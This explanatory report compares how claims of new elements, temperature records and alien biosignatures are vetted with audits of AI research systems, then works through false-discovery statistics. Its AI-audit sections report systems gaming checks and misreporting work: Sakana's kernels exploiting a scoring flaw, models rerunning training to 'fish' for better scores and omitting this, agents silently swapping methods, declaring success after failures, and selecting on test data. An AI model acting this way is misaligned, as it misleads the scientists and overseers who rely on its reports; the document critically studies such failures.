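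They argue that the checks should depend on what the model does. A model that selects interesting collisions doesn't have to be very good. If it keeps 60% of the real signals when a better one would keep 80%, the experiment needs more data, but its conclusion is still valid as long as physicists know what fraction the model keeps. A model that helps to predict the background needs stricter checks, because any bias in it directly affects the calculated significance. A model that scans for anything unusual should only be used to decide where to look. Physicists then have to test what it finds on data that the scan did not use.

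The review recommends a form of blind analysis for agents, in which the agent develops its method only on simulated data and gets the real data once, for the final test. The agent therefore cannot adjust its choices to fit chance patterns in the real data. A discovery claim should also be reproducible, independently validated and robust to reasonable changes of method.

These demands are sensible, but they rely heavily on simulations. A model can learn the quirks of a simulation, pass every test on simulated data and then fail on real data. Nobody can fully test a method on phenomena that nobody has observed, which are the ones that would count as discoveries. If a second model confirms a result using the same simulation, both can share the same error, as happened when OPERA repeated its measurement in November with the same faulty timing system. Checking an agent's analysis can also take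 as much work as writing it, because physics has no equivalent of the software that checks proofs in mathematics.

### New chemical elements

The newest elements are known from a few short-lived atoms. Two international unions, IUPAC for chemistry and IUPAP for physics, decide who discovered them. When a claim comes in, they appoint a joint working party of independent experts, none from a laboratory with a claim, to judge the published data. *On the discovery of new elements (IUPAC/IUPAP Report)* (Hofmann, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2020) reviews the criteria for discovery in preparation for claims to elements 119 and above.

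Under the 1991 definition, a laboratory has discovered a chemical element when it demonstrates "beyond reasonable doubt" that it has made a nucleus with a number of protons not identified before, and that the nucleus lasts at least 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. A nucleus needs roughly that long to acquire its outer electrons, without which it has no chemical properties.

The usual evidence for a new element is a decay chain. A heavy nucleus lodges in a detector and emits alpha particles one after another, each of which carries off two protons. If the chain ends at a nucleus that physicists already know, they can count backwards to identify the first one. For example, a chain that reaches element 112 after three alpha decays must have begun at element 118. If every nucleus in the chain is new, the laboratory needs other evidence, such as X-rays characteristic of one of the elements in the chain. Hofmann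 and colleagues warn against accepting a claim just because it meets most of the criteria. The experts have to weigh each piece of evidence by how uncertain it is.

Working parties that judge claims to new elements have been strict. In a 2003 report, *On the Claims for Discovery of Elements 110, 111, 112, 114, 116*, one working party accepted a German laboratory's claim to element 111. It found the data on elements 112, 114 and 116 good and their interpretation plausible, but did not yet credit anyone with discovering them. Element 112 was named in 2010, and elements 114 and 116 were named in 2012.

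This caution probably left at least one real observation without credit. In late 1998 a laboratory in Dubna, Russia, recorded a single decay chain and tentatively assigned it to one isotope of element 114. Data from later experiments suggest the chain came from a different isotope of 114 or from element 113, so the Dubna team may have seen element 113 years before anyone could demonstrate it. Hofmann and colleagues still think the 1998 result did not deserve recognition as a discovery, because nobody could have interpreted it reliably at the time.

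In 1999 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California fired krypton at lead and reported three decay chains from element 118, each with six alpha decays. Laboratories in Germany, Japan and France then searched for the element and found nothing. According to the American Physical Society, Berkeley's own repeat in 2000 also failed, and a review committee ruled out the most likely experimental errors. In 2001 one team member, Victor Ninov, reported another chain, but no colleague could find it in the data.

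The team went back to the 1999 files. Their retraction, *Non-Observation of the Production of Superheavy Nuclei*, says that the reported chains "are not in the original data files". Physics Today's *Lawrence Berkeley Lab concludes that evidence of element 118 was a fabrication* reports that the journal at first declined to publish the retraction because Ninov had taken his name off it. The laboratory later dismissed him.

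The criteria offer little protection against forgery, since a forger can fabricate a decay chain that appears to meet them. The Essex hermit thrush passed review for a similar reason. The Berkeley fraud came to light because other laboratories could try the same reaction and because Berkeley had kept its raw data. Reviewers of the Hastings Rarities could not repeat the observations or check any raw data.

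Element 118 exists. The New York Sun's *Researchers* reported that an American and Russian team had made three atoms of it with a different reaction. That result did not validate the 1999 claim, whose evidence was still worthless.

### The hottest temperature on Earth

On 13 September 1922, an observer at an Italian army base in El Azizia, Libya, recorded a temperature of 58 °C. For decades, reference works listed it as the highest ever measured. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, keeps the official archive of extremes and can appoint a panel of experts to examine a doubtful entry.

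It did so after the weather historian Christopher Burt questioned the reading in a blog post in October 2010. A month later, in *Update on World Heat Record (58°C/136.48F) at Al Azizia, Libya*, Burt (2010) reported that Khalid El Fadli, the director of Libya's weather service, did not accept it either.

Nobody could measure the temperature again, so the panel had to judge whether the old reading was believable. ASU News' *World's hottest temperature cools a bit* lists five concerns. The instrument was antiquated, the observer was probably inexperienced, the site was not typical of the surrounding desert, and the reading matched poorly with nearby stations and with later temperatures at El Azizia itself. The comparisons with other readings seem the most persuasive because they don't depend on guessing what happened at the base that day. Extreme heat usually covers a wide area, so neighbouring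 stations should have recorded similar temperatures. The panel thought the best explanation was that a new observer, who had not been trained to use an unsuitable instrument, had made a mistake.

In September 2012, 90 years after the reading, the WMO struck out the 58°C record. El Fadli, Cerveny and colleagues published the reasons in *World meteorological organization assessment of the purported world record 58°C temperature extreme*. El Fadli and Burt both co-wrote the paper, although each had doubted the reading before the review began. Claimants are kept off an element working party, but there is no obvious equivalent rule for people who already oppose a claim. In this case, the published reasons look strong enough to support the decision without relying on El Fadli's and Burt's judgment.

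The record passed to an even older reading, 56.7 °C at Death Valley, California, in July 1913. Some weather historians have questioned old temperature records in general, and the WMO says it will investigate any of them if someone presents new credible evidence. Until then a doubtful record stays on the list, much as an accepted bird does in California. This matters more for a list of extremes than for most lists, because the record is the highest of a vast number of readings, and a reading that is too high by mistake is much more likely to top the list than an accurate one.

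### Signs of life on K2-18b

No organisation rules on whether somebody has found life beyond Earth. In October 2021 James Green, then NASA's chief scientist, and colleagues proposed in *Nature* that scientists report such claims on a scale of seven levels:

| Level | What scientists have shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | They have detected a possible sign of life |
| 2 | It does not come from contamination |
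| 3 | Life could produce it in that environment |
| 4 | No known non-biological source is plausible there |
| 5 | A second, independent sign of life is present |
| 6 | New observations rule out alternatives that others proposed after the announcement |
| 7 | Independent follow-up finds behaviour that the biological explanation predicted |

The planet K2-18b orbits a small red star and has about 8.6 times the mass of Earth. When it crosses in front of the star, gases in its atmosphere absorb particular wavelengths of starlight, and the James Webb Space Telescope can measure this absorption. In 2023 a team led by Nikku Madhusudhan at Cambridge reported methane, carbon dioxide and weak evidence of dimethyl sulfide (DMS), a gas that on Earth comes mostly from living things. In April 2025 the team published results from a different range of wavelengths. *New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the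 Atmosphere of K2-18 b* (2025) reported DMS, DMDS (a related gas), or both, at three sigma.

Rosenfeld expected hundreds of false bumps a year at three sigma, and other astronomers soon disputed that the K2-18 b signal reached even that level. The April analysis had left out the telescope's earlier near-infrared data. *Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b* (2025) reports another group's analysis of all the data together, which found too little evidence for either gas.

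The sigma also depended on which gases the astronomers had considered. *Prospects for Detecting Signs of Life on Exoplanets in the JWST Era* (2025) explains that the 2023 hint, at 2.4 sigma, came from comparing a model with eleven gases to the same model without DMS. A worse fit without DMS shows that DMS adds something to the other ten gases, but a gas outside the list might fit the data just as well. Pica-Ciamarra, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Search for Trace Molecules in the Atmosphere of Exoplanet K2-18*, searched more widely and concluded that telling the candidates apart would take further observations.

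The claim also faces problems at the later levels. *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life* (2025) cites a model in which living things would have to release about 20 times as much sulfur gas as they do on Earth before DMS became detectable. *Organosulfur Chemistry on sub-Neptunes* (Davenport et al., March 2026) describes the detections as below three sigma and "highly disputed", and notes that astronomers also disagree about whether the planet could have an ocean. The claim has therefore not securely reached level 1, and level 3 is also disputed.

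### A verdict, a number or a scale

The element working parties and the WMO give a yes-or-no verdict, as bird committees do, because somebody has to name the element or print the record. Such a verdict doesn't show how close the decision was. A bird that barely passes, with an 8–1 vote, gets the same line on California's list as one that nobody doubts. Refusals are even less informative. Neither the Dubna chain of 1998 nor the Berkeley chains of 1999 were recognized, although the first probably came from a real superheavy nucleus and the others never existed.

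A numerical threshold is harder to adjust once the result is known, and outsiders can check whether a result has passed it. But a five-sigma threshold separates 4.9 from 5.0 sigma even though the evidence is almost the same, which is why Lyons would prefer physicists to quote the probability instead. A more serious weakness is that the number covers only the errors somebody thought to include. Bird committees could hardly use such a threshold, because they would need to know how often a common species looks exactly like the rare one. That figure was missing for both the Arkansas woodpecker and the Druridge Bay curlew.

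A graded scale handles partial results better and shows what work remains. But nobody is responsible for assigning the level, and the levels don't translate into odds. A claim can be at level 1 whether the chance of life is one in ten or one in a million, and a newspaper reader could easily take "level 1 of 7" to mean that scientists are a seventh of the way to confirming life. The levels also follow a fixed order, which evidence may not arrive in. Astronomers could show that only life would produce a certain gas on a planet while still arguing about whether the gas is there.

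A body that gives yes-or-no verdicts can avoid some of these problems by accepting a weaker claim, as California's committee did with the Arcata goose. Astronomers could do the same with K2-18b by accepting methane and carbon dioxide, which separate analyses have found, and recording DMS as not proven.

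## How reliable have the claims of AI research systems been?

AI research systems have a much shorter history than bird committees, and nobody keeps a list of their claims with a verdict on each. Even for the committees, which have decades of votes on record, the 2% error rate was only an expert's estimate, made by Peter Grant. We know about the reliability of AI research systems from a handful of audits. Most are small, developers ran some of them on their own systems, and the models are often out of date by the time the results appear. The audits also measure different things, such as how many statements are right, how many projects succeed, or how many claims come with enough evidence to be checked.

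### The Kosmos audit

Kosmos is an AI research system from the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives it a dataset and a question. Its agents search the literature and write and run analysis code for up to 12 hours, and then Kosmos writes a report in which every statement cites either a paper or the code behind it. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) present seven discoveries made this way, three of which reproduce findings that human scientists had already made.

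To measure accuracy, the team took 102 statements from three reports that it considered representative and asked expert scientists to mark each as supported or refuted. The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos cited. They checked statements about data by doing their own analysis and statements about the literature by doing their own search. For interpretations, they judged only whether the statement followed from a summary of the results, which they were told to assume was correct.

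The experts supported 79.4% of the statements. The paper gives only percentages for each type of statement, but the counts follow from them:

| Type of statement | Judged | Supported | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

Nineteen interpretations are too few for a precise figure, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. A scientific conclusion usually needs both a correct analysis and a reasonable interpretation of it. If those two kinds of error are independent, about half of such conclusions would be sound (0.855 × 0.579). Each discovery that Kosmos writes up contains about 25 claims, so a reader should expect about five to be wrong but wouldn't know which ones.

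The scoring was somewhat lenient. An expert could answer "unsure", and if the statement was badly formed, the team clarified it and asked again, so the experts judged some statements in a clearer form than Kosmos had written them. The abstract calls the judges "independent scientists", but the ten people credited with evaluating Kosmos's output are all co-authors of the paper, and one of them helped supervise the project at the company. The paper doesn't say which of the ten, if any, judged the 102 statements.

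The team also tested some of the discoveries by giving the claim and the data to Kosmos's own data analysis agent. All five runs supported one of the claims, a proposed reason why certain brain cells are vulnerable in old age. Because the agent was given the claim beforehand, its agreement is weaker evidence than the same result from an agent that wasn't. The team also tested the claim on another group's data, which is better evidence, but used the same agent for that analysis.

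Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that Kosmos tends to make excessively strong claims and to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. They argue that it doesn't need to be right every time, as long as its wide search reliably turns up true and interesting things. That is reasonable if an expert has time to check the output, which they admit is slow.

### Whole research projects

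A system can get most statements right and still fail to complete a project. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to take language models from an idea to a finished machine learning paper with as little human help as possible. They divided the planning among six agents, had a coding assistant run the experiments, and pursued four ideas. Three failed during the experiments or when the results were evaluated. The fourth led to a paper on why a method of detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety training can fail. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the paper and 47 others from 254 submissions.

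One of the failures shows how a false claim can arise without any false data. The plan was to combine two published methods for training a system to plan ahead. Training hit time limits after 1% of the steps, so the coding agent switched to a simpler, standard design, which it described as more efficient and in line with current research. If nobody had noticed, the paper could have reported results for a method the agent had never tested. Trehan and Chopra call this "implementation drift" and saw it in three of the four projects. They also found that the agents forgot earlier decisions, reverted to outdated software despite instructions, and declared success after obvious failures.

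Four attempts with one success are too few to give a good estimate of the success rate, and the models date from 2025. Newer ones have made some of the same mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model. The target was the improvement that human researchers had reported in a recent paper, which neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of that improvement, and Fable 5's achieved none.

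Both models had reported better results than these. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. The transcripts show that both recognised the effect, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Fable 5's paper mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. The next section covers how much such unreported runs can inflate a result.

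Owen and Bye work at Epoch AI, a research group that has also tested models on its own staff's work. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) described a trial of six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a further round in November, graded by hand. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings.

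These scores are not error rates, because a cluttered chart loses marks even if it is accurate, and one false conclusion could ruin a report that meets every other requirement. Epoch had also dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably, so the average leaves out work that AI can already do. Two models with nearly equal benchmark scores differed by 17 points on actual work, which may be the more useful finding for someone deciding whether to trust a result.

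### Missing evidence

Many AI research claims lack detail, as do most of the records that the British Birds Rarities Committee rejects. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined what a reviewer could inspect for 24 systems, most of them built for machine learning research. Code was available for twenty, but the random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) or logs needed to reproduce a run were available for only nine. Only nine had any reported method of checking that their findings were new. Ding and colleagues call this the "verification gap".

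The count of novelty checks is approximate because the people coding the papers agreed less about these checks than about which files were available. A missing log doesn't make a result false, so the survey estimates how many claims would be hard to prove but not how many are wrong.

Reviewers can judge a paper much more accurately when they have its logs as well as the manuscript. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes an audit in which Luo and colleagues looked for flaws such as test data leaking into training, or results selected after the fact. An auditor who saw only the manuscript was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 81.5% for one who also saw the workflow files. If half the papers were flawed and the auditor was equally accurate on flawed and sound papers, a favourable verdict based on the manuscript alone would multiply the odds that a paper was sound by about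 1.2, which makes it almost worthless as evidence. A favourable verdict based on the workflow files as well would multiply those odds by 4.4.

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes XCIENTIST, a system that links each claim it makes to the sources, code and test conditions behind it. In the developers' own audit, between 3.6% and 16.7% of XCIENTIST's claims either did not match the evidence or could not be verified, a lower share than for three other systems in every comparison. Most of the advantage came from having fewer unverifiable claims, so XCIENTIST keeps better records but may not make many fewer mistakes.

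### Known results presented as new

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site had marked the problems as open, which meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing published papers. Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicised the results, acknowledged that the solutions came from the literature and said that finding them was still valuable.

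The solutions were correct, so checking the mathematics would not have exposed the problem. Suppose 2% of the problems listed as open had a published solution that Bloom had missed. Suppose also that a model of that time could find and recognise any such solution but could solve only 0.1% of the problems by itself. A correct solution from the model would then be about 20 times as likely to be an old one as a new one. The obvious first step in 2025 was therefore to ask where GPT-5 had got the solutions. The odds have since changed, because AI systems have now solved Erdős problems that really were open.

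The exaggeration in the Erdős case came from people. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, and the researchers who ran it had described the problems as "listed as open". AI research systems can also exaggerate on their own. When Beel and colleagues evaluated Sakana's AI Scientist, which writes machine learning papers, they found that it labelled well-known ideas as novel. In Epoch's test, GPT-6 Astra had probably seen the human researchers' paper in training. It based its method on theirs and searched the starting code for the name of their technique, but its write-up did not mention the technique or any earlier work behind the method. Owen and Bye could tell because they had the transcript, but a reviewer with only the write-up would have needed to know the literature to notice the omission.

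### Misread data at the A-Lab

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its software picks a material that calculations predict will be stable, proposes a recipe, and has robots mix and heat the powders. It then identifies the product by X-ray diffraction, which scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how the atoms are arranged. In November 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted.

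Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, publicly questioned the identifications within days. In March 2024, Palgrave, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and colleagues published an analysis in *PRX Energy* of 43 of the laboratory's products and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials.

The most common problem was telling new compounds from known materials that resemble them. In the predicted compounds, each element has its own positions in the crystal, but in real crystals similar metals often share positions at random, and the result may be a material that chemists already know. An ordered compound usually produces extra peaks in the diffraction pattern, but they can be faint, and the automated analysis did not reliably distinguish ordered from disordered materials. Palgrave, Schoop and colleagues thought that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were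 probably known, disordered materials. It was also hard to rule out a more common lookalike in the Arkansas woodpecker video.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, replied that the team had aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, and conceded that a human could analyse the diffraction patterns better. His reply is a fair defence of the robots' performance, since they made dozens of compounds with little help, but a weaker defence of the claim that the compounds were novel. Ding and colleagues still cite the case as a warning that an autonomous laboratory's success depends on how well it can identify what it made.

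The critics could do this work because the A-Lab team had published its diffraction patterns. They used the same data and reached a different conclusion, as the California committee did with the Monterey scoter. Kosmos made a more ordinary error in one analysis of mouse brains. It reported a very strong correlation between two substances, but an expert who repeated the work found only a weak one that was not statistically significant. Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice.

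### A flaw in the scoring program

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes small programs, called kernels, for Nvidia's graphics chips. The company said the kernels ran common machine learning operations 10 to 100 times as fast as standard software. The system wrote many versions of each kernel, and a scoring program checked whether each version's output was correct and timed how long it took to run.

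Outside programmers tried the kernels and soon found that some of the speedups were not real. One that had appeared to run 150 times as fast as the standard version was actually about three times slower. The scoring program had computed the correct answer first and left it in the chip's memory, so a kernel that did almost none of the work could return that answer, pass the check and finish very quickly.

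Sakana acknowledged the fault, said that its system had found a way to "cheat", and promised to strengthen the scoring program and revise its paper. The company had run a correctness check, which many claims don't get. But the system produced many kernels and kept whichever scored best, so the process favored kernels that exploited flaws in the check as well as kernels that were fast. A kernel that exploits a flaw is likely to top a list of speeds, much as a mistaken reading can top a list of record temperatures.

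Once the kernels were public, anyone with the right chip could easily test them. Lucas Beyer, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, pointed out that Sakana's own results included two wildly different timings of the same kernel, which should have prompted questions before the announcement. A scoring flaw would be much harder to notice in a field where repeating the measurement takes a year.

### Conclusions that outrun the data

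Sometimes the data are correct and the system concludes too much from them. In the same mouse study, Kosmos compared animals that had been allowed to cool into a torpor-like state with animals that researchers had treated in the same way but kept warm. It looked at the share of certain membrane fats that were polyunsaturated, a type that keeps membranes fluid in the cold:

| Group | Polyunsaturated share |
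|---|---|
| Cooled | 31.0% |
| Untreated controls | 30.6% |
| Treated but kept warm | 30.0% |

Kosmos concluded that the change pointed to a way the brain adapts to cold that could help preserve its membranes. The expert who judged this accepted the figures but refuted the conclusion. The cooled and warm groups differed by only one percentage point, and the controls, which fell in between, did not differ significantly from either. It was unclear whether such a small shift would affect a membrane, and other changes in the membrane could have cancelled it out. A reviewer could have accepted the weaker claim that the cooled mice had a slightly higher share than the warm ones.

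GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake in Epoch's October trial. While running a small experiment on other models, it set their token budget (the limit on how much text they could produce) too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. According to Hong and colleagues, it then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. OPERA's physicists also had a fault in their equipment, but they spent months looking for one before they announced their result.

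An AI system can also get a correct result and explain it wrongly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes agents in physics simulations that reached the right answer while defending the wrong mechanism. A reviewer who checked only the answer would have passed them, but someone who used the mechanism to predict a new case would probably have made a wrong prediction.

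This kind of failure may be the hardest to remove. The other three have fairly mechanical remedies, such as a better literature search, a second analysis of the data or a more secure scoring program. Deciding how much the data support takes judgement, and the experts who assessed Kosmos found that interpretation was the weakest part of its work. Kosmos dates from 2025, but in November 2026 Epoch's staff found that much stronger models still struggled to pick out the key findings.

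### The refutability gap

The mathematician Elchanan Mossel has a more general complaint. Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, argues that many reports of language models doing new science are not properly scientific claims, because outsiders have no way to show that they are false. He gives several reasons:

- **Uncertain novelty.** Nobody outside the company can search a model's training data, so a "new" result may be an old one in different words or another language.
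- **Unreported failures.** Researchers tend to publish the attempts that worked, which makes a model look more capable than it is.
- **Undisclosed human help.** Without the full transcript, a reader can't tell how much of the idea came from the scientist's prompts.
- **No comparison without AI.** A claim that AI sped up the research requires some estimate of what the same people would have achieved without it.

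Companies also keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment. Mossel would require public access to the training code, the training data, the model and the full transcript before anyone treats a discovery attributed to AI as scientifically valid.

Mossel's main example is a study in which Google DeepMind, the mathematician Terence Tao and colleagues tried a system called AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. He praises the choice of problems but objects that the researchers did not publish the full history of prompts and failed attempts, or the total computing cost. They partly answer this objection by reporting in the abstract that AlphaEvolve only rediscovered the best known solution in most cases, so they did not hide the problems where it made no improvement. They still don't show how many attempts each success took.

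The Kosmos paper also answers some of the objections. Its developers link every statement to a source and publish the instructions they gave. Two of the findings they chose for Kosmos to reproduce were unpublished or too recent to be in the models' training data. The published instructions show why Mossel wants transcripts. In the solar cell study, the scientists warned Kosmos that it had previously miscalculated one of the measurements and told it to prefer their figures if its own disagreed. For one of the Alzheimer's studies, they rewrote the titles and summaries of the discoveries before Kosmos produced its final report. The paper also mentions, without showing the results, that preliminary runs for three discoveries gave different results when the data were prepared differently.

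The Kosmos team has only estimates of how long the same work would take without AI. Seven research groups said that the findings of a full run would have taken them 6.1 months on average. They gave these estimates after reading the findings, which may have made the route to them seem more or less obvious than it would have been. A proper comparison would give the same data to similar scientists working without Kosmos.

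Trehan and Chopra published their prompts and outputs, which is most of what Mossel asks for on human help, but their account is not entirely consistent. In the checklist they filled in for the conference, they said that people contributed only a final "sanity check" and minor copy-editing to the writing. In their later paper, they describe two rounds of editing by people working with the coding assistant. The second was to tone down overoptimistic claims, so it matters when estimating how reliable the system would be on its own.

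Mossel's requirements seem too strict as a test of whether a finding is true. No leading company publishes its training data, so every discovery made with a closed model would fail, including a correct proof that anyone could check. The requirements make more sense as a test of whether a model deserves credit for reasoning its way to a result without copying it. A reviewer can check whether a finding is new to science without the training data by searching the published literature, which is what exposed the Erdős mistake.

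Unreported failures can make an experimental finding less likely to be true, though they don't affect whether a proof is valid. If a system tests 1,000 drugs and reports only the one that seemed to work, readers need to know about the other 999 to judge whether that result was due to chance.

### When the checkers are wrong

Most of these audits treat the human judge as correct, but *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) suggests caution about that. It tested models on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra eventually scored 49 out of 50, at an average cost of under $3 a problem. The checkers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the mistakes turned out to be in the human solutions.

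This will happen more often as models improve. Suppose the official solutions to 1,000 problems are wrong 6% of the time, a model is wrong 2% of the time, and the two never make the same mistake. They will disagree on about 79 problems, and the model will be right on about 59 of these. A checker who always trusts the official solution would score the model at 92% when its true accuracy is 98%, and would miss about 59 chances to correct the official solutions.

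The Kosmos figures are less sensitive to wrong verdicts. If the experts misjudged 5% of true statements and 5% of false ones, the true overall accuracy would be about 83% instead of 79%, and the accuracy of interpretations would be about 59% instead of 58%.

Experts can settle a disagreement about a physics calculation by working through the steps again, but they may have no similar way to settle whether a shift in membrane fats is meaningful. The way checkers review disagreements can also bias a model's score. If they recheck only the answers they marked wrong, the score can go up but never down, because nobody looks again at a wrong answer that happened to match a wrong solution. Rechecking a random sample of the answers marked right would show how often this happens.

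## How do false positives build up when a system tests thousands of ideas?

If a system tests 1,000 drugs and reports the one that seemed to work, its result could be a false positive even if it ran every test correctly. Some useless drugs will do well by luck, and the more drugs the system tests, the more of these there will be.

Suppose an AI research system tests whether each of 10,000 compounds slows memory loss, and 1% of them do. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the compound does nothing. The system announces a discovery whenever the p-value is below 5%, its significance threshold. Each test has a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

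The tests detect 80 of the 100 true effects. They also pass 5% of the 9,900 false hypotheses, which is 495. The system therefore reports 575 discoveries, and 86% of them are false. This share is called the false discovery rate, though statisticians define the rate as an average over many repetitions, since luck varies from run to run. It is far above 5% because the threshold limits only the share of false hypotheses that pass, and false hypotheses outnumber true ones 99 to 1.

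Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, made this arithmetic famous. If α is the threshold, 1 − β the power and π the base rate, then

false discovery rate = α(1 − π) ÷ [α(1 − π) + (1 − β)π]

Pauker pointed out in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (2005) that this is Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio of power divided by threshold. Here the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.05 = 16, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into 16 to 99. Ioannidis's example was a search through 100,000 gene variants, about ten of which affect schizophrenia risk. With 60% power, a variant that barely passed the 5% threshold would have about a 0.12% chance of being one of the ten.

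Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a comment also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, objected that no study can provide more than modest evidence under Ioannidis's model. Ioannidis replied that the formula works with any threshold, and that findings in his examples had between a 0.1% and an 85% chance of being true, depending on the study design. The 86% likewise applies when we know only that a discovery passed the threshold. If all the true effects are equally large, a discovery with a p-value of exactly 0.04 has about a 3% chance of being true, and one with a p-value of 0.00001 has about a 96% chance.

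### Stricter thresholds and replication

Lowering the threshold to 0.5% cuts the false discoveries from 495 to about 50. If the system still finds 80 true effects, the false discovery rate drops to 38%. But keeping the power at 80% would take about 70% more data in each of the 10,000 tests. Without the extra data, the power falls to about 50%, and half the discoveries are false.

Replication needs less data because the system only has to repeat the 575 tests that passed. If it keeps the 5% threshold and runs one independent replication of the same quality, 64 true effects and about 25 false ones pass again. This lowers the false discovery rate to 28% and adds less than 6% to the data used in the original tests. A larger replication, with 2.5 times as much data per test and a 0.5% threshold, would keep 76 true effects and two or three false ones, and would add about 15%.

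*Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) extended Ioannidis's formula to repeated studies. Moonesinghe and colleagues warned that replication helps much less when the studies have low power. At 20% power, a significant result multiplies the odds that a finding is true by only 4, so two such results raise the odds only as much as one result at 80% power. They also cited a survey of genetic research in which only six of 166 associations studied at least three times had replicated consistently.

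Failed replications have to count too. Suppose ten systems each test all 10,000 hypotheses, and people accept any hypothesis that at least one system confirms. They will accept practically all 100 true hypotheses and about 3,970 false ones, so the false discovery rate will be almost 98%. Ioannidis made the same point about popular research fields, where many teams chase the same result and an isolated success is weaker evidence.

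The 28% figure also holds only if the replication's errors are independent of those in the original tests. If one in ten of the 495 false discoveries came from a coding fault that the replication repeats, about 72 would pass the replication instead of 25, and 53% of the replicated discoveries would be false.

### The analyses a reader never sees

A similar problem can occur when a system tests a single hypothesis. To test whether a drug slows memory loss, a system has to decide which patients to exclude, which other factors to adjust for and how to measure memory. Suppose the drug does nothing, and the system tries 20 independent analyses and reports the best. The chance that none of them reaches 5% significance is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the system has a 64% chance of finding a "significant" effect that doesn't exist. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, which lowers that figure, but a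 system can easily try more than 20.

*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) describes the damage from running many analyses and keeping the best as a shrinking likelihood ratio. One planned analysis with 80% power has a ratio of 16. The best of 20 analyses has a ratio of at most 1 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.6, because a useless drug would pass at least one of them 64% of the time. If the system kept the best of 20 for all 10,000 hypotheses, more than 98% of its discoveries would be false, hardly better than picking hypotheses at random.

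Suppose a paper reports a p-value of 0.03. A reader can take that figure at face value if the system ran only one analysis, but if it ran 20 independent ones, noise alone had a 46% chance of producing a p-value that low. The paper could read the same in both cases. A reader who knows the number of analyses can correct for it, but one who has to guess will either trust a result picked from 20 analyses too much or unfairly discount a result that came from only one.

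Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) showed in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* that some systems select results in this way. They gave AI Scientist v2, a newer version of Sakana's system, five candidate experiments to choose from. They then reversed the scores on the test data, which is meant only for a final check, so that the candidate with the worst training results had the best test score. The system never picked that candidate before the reversal, but picked it 49% of the time afterward. As in the audit described in the previous section, an AI auditor judged more accurately with the logs and code (70% correct) than from the paper alone (53.5%).

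Rerunning the same experiment has a similar effect. In the Epoch AI trial described in the previous section, two models repeated almost identical training runs until a run scored well. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five runs will be on average 1.2 points above the method's true level, and the best of 20 will be 1.9 points above.

The prompt can also steer a model's choice of analysis. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had four language models carry out almost 5,000 analyses of three datasets. At one extreme, the prompt called the hypothesis implausible, and at the other, it encouraged the model to look for support. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these extremes, depending on the dataset. Excluding the third of runs that an AI auditor rejected narrowed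 the gap but did not close it.

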